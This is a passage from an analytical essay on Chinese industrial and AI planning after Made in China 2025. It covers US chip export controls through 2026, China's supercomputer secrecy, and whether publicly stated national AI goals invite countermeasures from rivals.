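The 2015 plan already set a goal of producing 70% of core components in China, and American pressure strengthened that aim. It also made officials less patient. According to The Wire China, they turned to more direct intervention, which increased waste. American countermeasures may have slowed China in the hardest technologies while giving it a stronger reason to replace foreign suppliers everywhere else.

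### A quieter successor

In May 2025 officials were drafting a new version of the plan that would prioritize technology such as chip-making equipment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Mulls New Made-in-China Plan Despite US Call to Rebalance* (2025). The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that the new version might take a different name to avoid Western criticism. Jiao Xinwang, a Chinese policy adviser, told MNI that it might have a lower profile than the original, which the premier had signed (*China To Stabilise Manufacturing's Share Of GDP*, 2025).

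The plans of autumn 2026 look much like what Jiao expected. On 22 October the industry ministry and seven other agencies released a five-year plan for industrial foundations, such as core components and basic materials. The 2015 plan set its 40% and 70% targets in this area, but the new goals are much vaguer. By 2030 China is to have "significantly alleviated" its weaknesses and reached "internationally advanced levels" overall, in the English wording of Xinhua's *China unveils five-year plan to strengthen industrial foundation, upgrade manufacturing* (2026). Jia (2026), reporting for *China Youth Daily*, lists four further goals, none of them numerical, for better product quality, well-known brands, specialised companies and funding.

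The diagnosis has barely changed. An academician quoted by Xinhua calls China's industrial foundation "large but not strong", the phrase the State Council used about manufacturing in 2015. The new plan also comes under the leading group that Beijing set up that year to oversee Made in China 2025. The *Economic Information Daily* (2026) reports that this is the first plan for industrial foundations that Beijing has released to the public, so Beijing has not become more secretive about the subject.

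Broader guidelines, which Xinhua (2026) published in full on 9 October, promote information technology, new materials, robots, electric vehicles, medicines and aerospace, all of which were on the 2015 list. They do so under the name "new quality productive forces", which is harder for foreign media to use in a headline. Officials also face punishment under the guidelines for blind investment that causes major losses. Huzhou's milk-tea factory would be a good example of this problem.

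China still publishes numerical targets where they are unlikely to alarm foreign suppliers. In August the industry ministry announced targets of 500 zero-carbon factories by 2030 and about 100 demonstration industrial parks by 2035. By November official coverage was presenting the new sector plans partly as an opportunity for foreigners. Xinhua's *China's emerging, future industries achieve momentum via new blueprints* (2026) describes "potential entry points for international partners" and cites the American glassmaker Corning, which is expanding in China.

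The new wording suggests that Chinese officials think the old slogan and market-share targets hurt China abroad. They may still publish such targets in other documents, since most of the figures that angered foreign companies in 2015 came from the roadmap rather than the plan itself.

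## What the episode implies for national AI targets

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) in July 2017, a month before USTR opened the Section 301 investigation and a year before the first tariffs, so it could not reflect any lessons from the tariffs. When the plan came out, Made in China 2025 had drawn little more than complaints from business groups.

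The plan has three stages, set out here as translated by Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, a study for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute:

| By | China's intended position in AI | Output of the core AI industry | Output of related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In line with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) | 5 trillion yuan |
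| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) | 10 trillion yuan |

The figures are for gross output, meaning sales to final users plus sales to other industries. Core AI seems to cover general-purpose technology such as algorithms, chips and computer vision, while related industries include smart vehicles and robots. The line between them is unclear. One market-research firm expected the Chinese AI industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target required the industry to grow tenfold in three years.

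Unlike the 2015 roadmap's targets, these output figures don't reserve a share of any market for Chinese suppliers. China could meet all of them even if a foreign company increased its sales there. The 2030 ranking is the goal most likely to worry a rival government.

### AI goals after the muting

Chinese leaders mostly kept talking about AI as openly as before after mid-2018. If they had decided then that open ambition was too damaging, we would expect them to have become quieter about AI as well.

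Greg Allen, an American analyst, visited China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. His account, *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019), describes a Politburo study session on AI that President Xi led in October 2018, months after state media had stopped naming Made in China 2025. Xi's published remarks repeated the main aims of both plans, which were to reach world-leading levels in AI and depend less on foreign technology. That July, a Tsinghua University professor had told an international forum in Beijing that China was in a race of "two giants" with the United States.

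Chinese officials changed their tone on military risk. Several told Allen that they worried about an AI arms race, a subject the 2017 AI plan does not address. Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, called publicly for cooperation to prevent the threat. These statements may have been meant partly to reassure foreigners. But Allen found that China was aggressively developing military AI, and he reports no official who regretted publishing the goals.

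Allen did hear a lesson about chips. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators in November 2018 that the American ban on ZTE showed why China needed core technology under its own control. Beijing seems to have concluded that it depended too much on American suppliers, and only secondarily that it had talked too much about its goals.

The Chinese government also named five companies as national AI champions in 2018: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. This gave Washington a list of potential targets. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put iFlytek and SenseTime on the Entity List, citing the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It left off the other three, which were much larger, so being a champion was evidently not enough to get a company listed.

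### The chip rule of October 2022

The strongest evidence that announcing AI goals can hurt a country is a sentence in the American export-control rule of 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence to send advanced computing chips to China, and officials were to refuse most applications by default. It also restricted the equipment for making such chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, explained the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a quintillion calculations a second, and added in the same sentence that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030".

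Officials were still using the 2017 AI plan against China more than five years after its publication, and they cited the announcement itself. They focused on its ranking goal and ignored its output targets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) quotes Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler giving a slightly weaker version of that goal, that China "seeks to become a world leader" in AI by 2030.

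The bureau gave several other grounds, though:

- China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and to run autonomous military systems.
- It was using supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones.
- It was using AI to monitor its citizens without regard for their rights.
- Its policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research, made it hard to tell which chips would end up in weapons.

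If the bureau had deleted the sentence about 2030, these grounds would still be sufficient for an export control based on national security. The bureau would have had a much weaker case if China had announced the goal but had no military use for the chips. The section on chip-making equipment does not mention the AI goal.

Officials also drew up the controls differently from the 2018 tariffs. USTR started from products that benefit from Chinese industrial plans, while the 2022 rule uses technical thresholds, such as logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre processes or better, which officials could identify without the 2017 AI plan. The plan's announcement might have helped persuade them that the matter was urgent, but it is a secondary reason in the text of the rule.

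### American chip policy since 2022

China's goal for 2030 has stayed the same since 2017, while American chip policy has changed direction several times. The bureau tightened the rule in October 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the limits. By December 2025 the bureau was approving sales of more powerful chips.

The bureau licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to American government records reported by EconoTimes (2026). The records list them as approved but not shipped. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

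Beijing restricted imports of H200 AI chips that Washington had licensed. The first H200s to reach ByteDance and Tencent, in August, came in under case-by-case Chinese import licences. Most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Washington then tightened its policy again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The official announcement, the Bureau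 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), justifies the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies getting round existing controls and does not mention China's AI goals.

Congress may go further. After a spy scandal, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that a consensus was growing for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). That bill had not become law by early December.

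China's AI goal has not changed since 2017, so it cannot explain why Washington loosened its chip controls in 2025 and tightened them in 2026. Espionage, smuggling and loopholes better explain the recent tightening. The goal could still be one reason the United States has chip controls at all.

### The supercomputers that went quiet

Chinese supercomputing centres did become secretive, which makes them a useful comparison. For years they had competed openly in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, for which operators run a standard benchmark and submit the results voluntarily. China first took the top place in 2010, and by 2017 it had 202 machines on the list against 143 for the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*.

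Washington had begun to respond before Beijing issued either of its plans. In February 2015, the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List. The university was using American processors in supercomputers that officials believed were simulating nuclear explosions.

In June 2019 the department added five more organisations to the Entity List, including the supercomputer maker Sugon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) gives the reasons, noting that Sugon "has publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses". Sugon's openness clearly gave Washington evidence to use against it. But Sugon had disclosed who its customers were, which is more damaging than announcing an ambition to lead the world.

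The next round of restrictions fits the theory less well. The article *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* cites an unnamed source who said two Chinese exascale machines completed the TOP500 benchmark in March 2021. Their operators did not publish the results. The Commerce Department still restricted organisations behind the machines that April. American officials presumably had other ways of following the programme, so withholding the results did not protect it.

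Accounts differ on when China stopped taking part in the ranking, probably because it withdrew gradually. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, while The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), a Reuters story, gives 2023. In South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a Chinese scientist blamed worsening relations with the United States. According to Asia Financial, Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, similarly said Beijing feared tougher American action if it boasted about its machines.

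These explanations are plausible, but none comes from a Chinese official speaking on the record. Export controls also made it harder for Chinese centres to get new hardware, so some may have had fewer machines to enter.

### What secrecy costs

The secrecy left American officials less sure which country had the faster machines, a question they considered essential to national security. *The US-China Supercomputer Rivalry* (Woo, 2024) described academics searching Chinese research papers for clues and cornering Chinese colleagues at conferences. Dongarra thought China might have three exascale machines running, more than any other country (Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*).

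This kind of uncertainty can also provoke countermeasures. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Woo that a supercomputer could decide a fight by making a weapon even 1% better. Officials who believe this can't safely assume that the hidden machines are slow, so secrecy pushes them to plan for the worst case. A country that hides a modest programme may then face controls designed for a more advanced one.

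Openness would sometimes have made China look weaker. In 2018, Ding built a rough index of AI potential from public data, and China scored 17 to the United States' 33. He offered the result to correct the belief that China was winning.

China returned to the ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that debuted in first place. It reached 2.198 exaflops (quintillions of calculations per second), and the fastest American entry reached 1.809, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The published results also showed a limitation. LineShine came fourth on a test closer to AI work, and it has no specialised AI chips, probably because the tools for making them are still under American export controls.

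Experts told The Standard that China probably wanted recognition for its chip design. But Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, notes that the processor's exact model, manufacturer and fabrication process are not stated. Those would be the most useful details for an American official deciding which company to restrict next. China advertised the result but withheld those details, which seems more sensible than hiding the whole machine.

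### What Beijing responds to

Chinese behaviour also helps test whether governments react to rivals' goals or to their capabilities. According to Ding, two professors who advised on the 2017 AI plan told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo was the "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in March 2016. DeepMind had demonstrated a capability for which no government had announced a target.

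Some analysts also see similarities between the 2017 AI plan and three reports on AI from the Obama administration, the first published in October 2016. Ding reports that the Chinese military increased its spending on AI after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, a programme to keep the American military's technological lead. He warns that Americans may be too quick to assume that China reacts to events as they would. If he is right about these cases, published American strategies led China to compete harder, which can harm the country that published them even if no one imposes tariffs or export controls.

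In July 2025 the United States issued a more openly competitive plan than China's. The introduction to America's AI Action Plan, signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, calls it "our roadmap to victory" in the AI race. If explicit goals reliably provoke countermeasures, this plan should have provoked them.

The plan did not clearly cause any Chinese countermeasure. Three days after its release, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. He was speaking at an annual conference in Shanghai, so he may not have been responding to the plan. China's strongest economic measure that year, its broad export controls on rare earths in October, came less than two weeks after Washington extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies.

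Beijing has been much more direct about restrictions. In July 2026 it denounced the chip bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its limits on H200 imports also make sense as protection against a supplier that could cut China off again.

The comparison is imperfect. The United States already led in AI, so Beijing learned little from Washington's stated wish to win. China also had no equivalent of advanced chips to withhold from American AI companies, although rare earths gave it leverage over the wider economy. A government with fewer ways to respond may stay quiet even if a rival's goal alarms it.

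### How far the claim extends to AI

The general claim that explicit AI goals invite countermeasures is mostly an inference from cases like these. The closest published claims are narrower. insideHPC describes a consensus theory that revealing China's supercomputers could bring more sanctions, but this concerns capability rather than goals. The Chinese officials who reportedly regretted the publicity in 2018 were talking specifically about Made in China 2025.

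The inference holds only if a rival learns something from the goal that it could not easily learn elsewhere and controls something the other country needs. The second condition clearly held for the 2022 rule, since China depended on foreign chips and chip-making equipment. The first is more doubtful, because American officials could already see Chinese research papers, supercomputers and military purchases, and the output targets did not show which chips to restrict. The announced goal probably helped them most in explaining the policy to Congress, allies and the public.

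The episode suggests that the wording of a target matters. Unlike a target for using AI at home, a promise to lead the world by a certain year is easy to quote and implies that someone else will lose.

AI Plus, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets domestic targets that China could meet without overtaking any other country. The programme aims for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, call for carrying out AI Plus across the economy, but they still call for seizing the high ground in AI applications.

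Beijing may not have chosen adoption targets to calm Washington. It has good economic reasons to want companies to use AI, and in 2018 Ding already described economic benefit as the main force behind Chinese AI development. Wider use requires more computing power, so American officials who want to limit China's chip supply have reason to care about AI Plus as well.

The milder targets have not so far led Washington to treat China more leniently. The remote-access rule came in November 2026, more than a year after AI Plus, and Congress was still pursuing the Blackwell ban that December. But Beijing has not withdrawn its goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, so Washington has not yet had to respond to a China that has only adoption targets.
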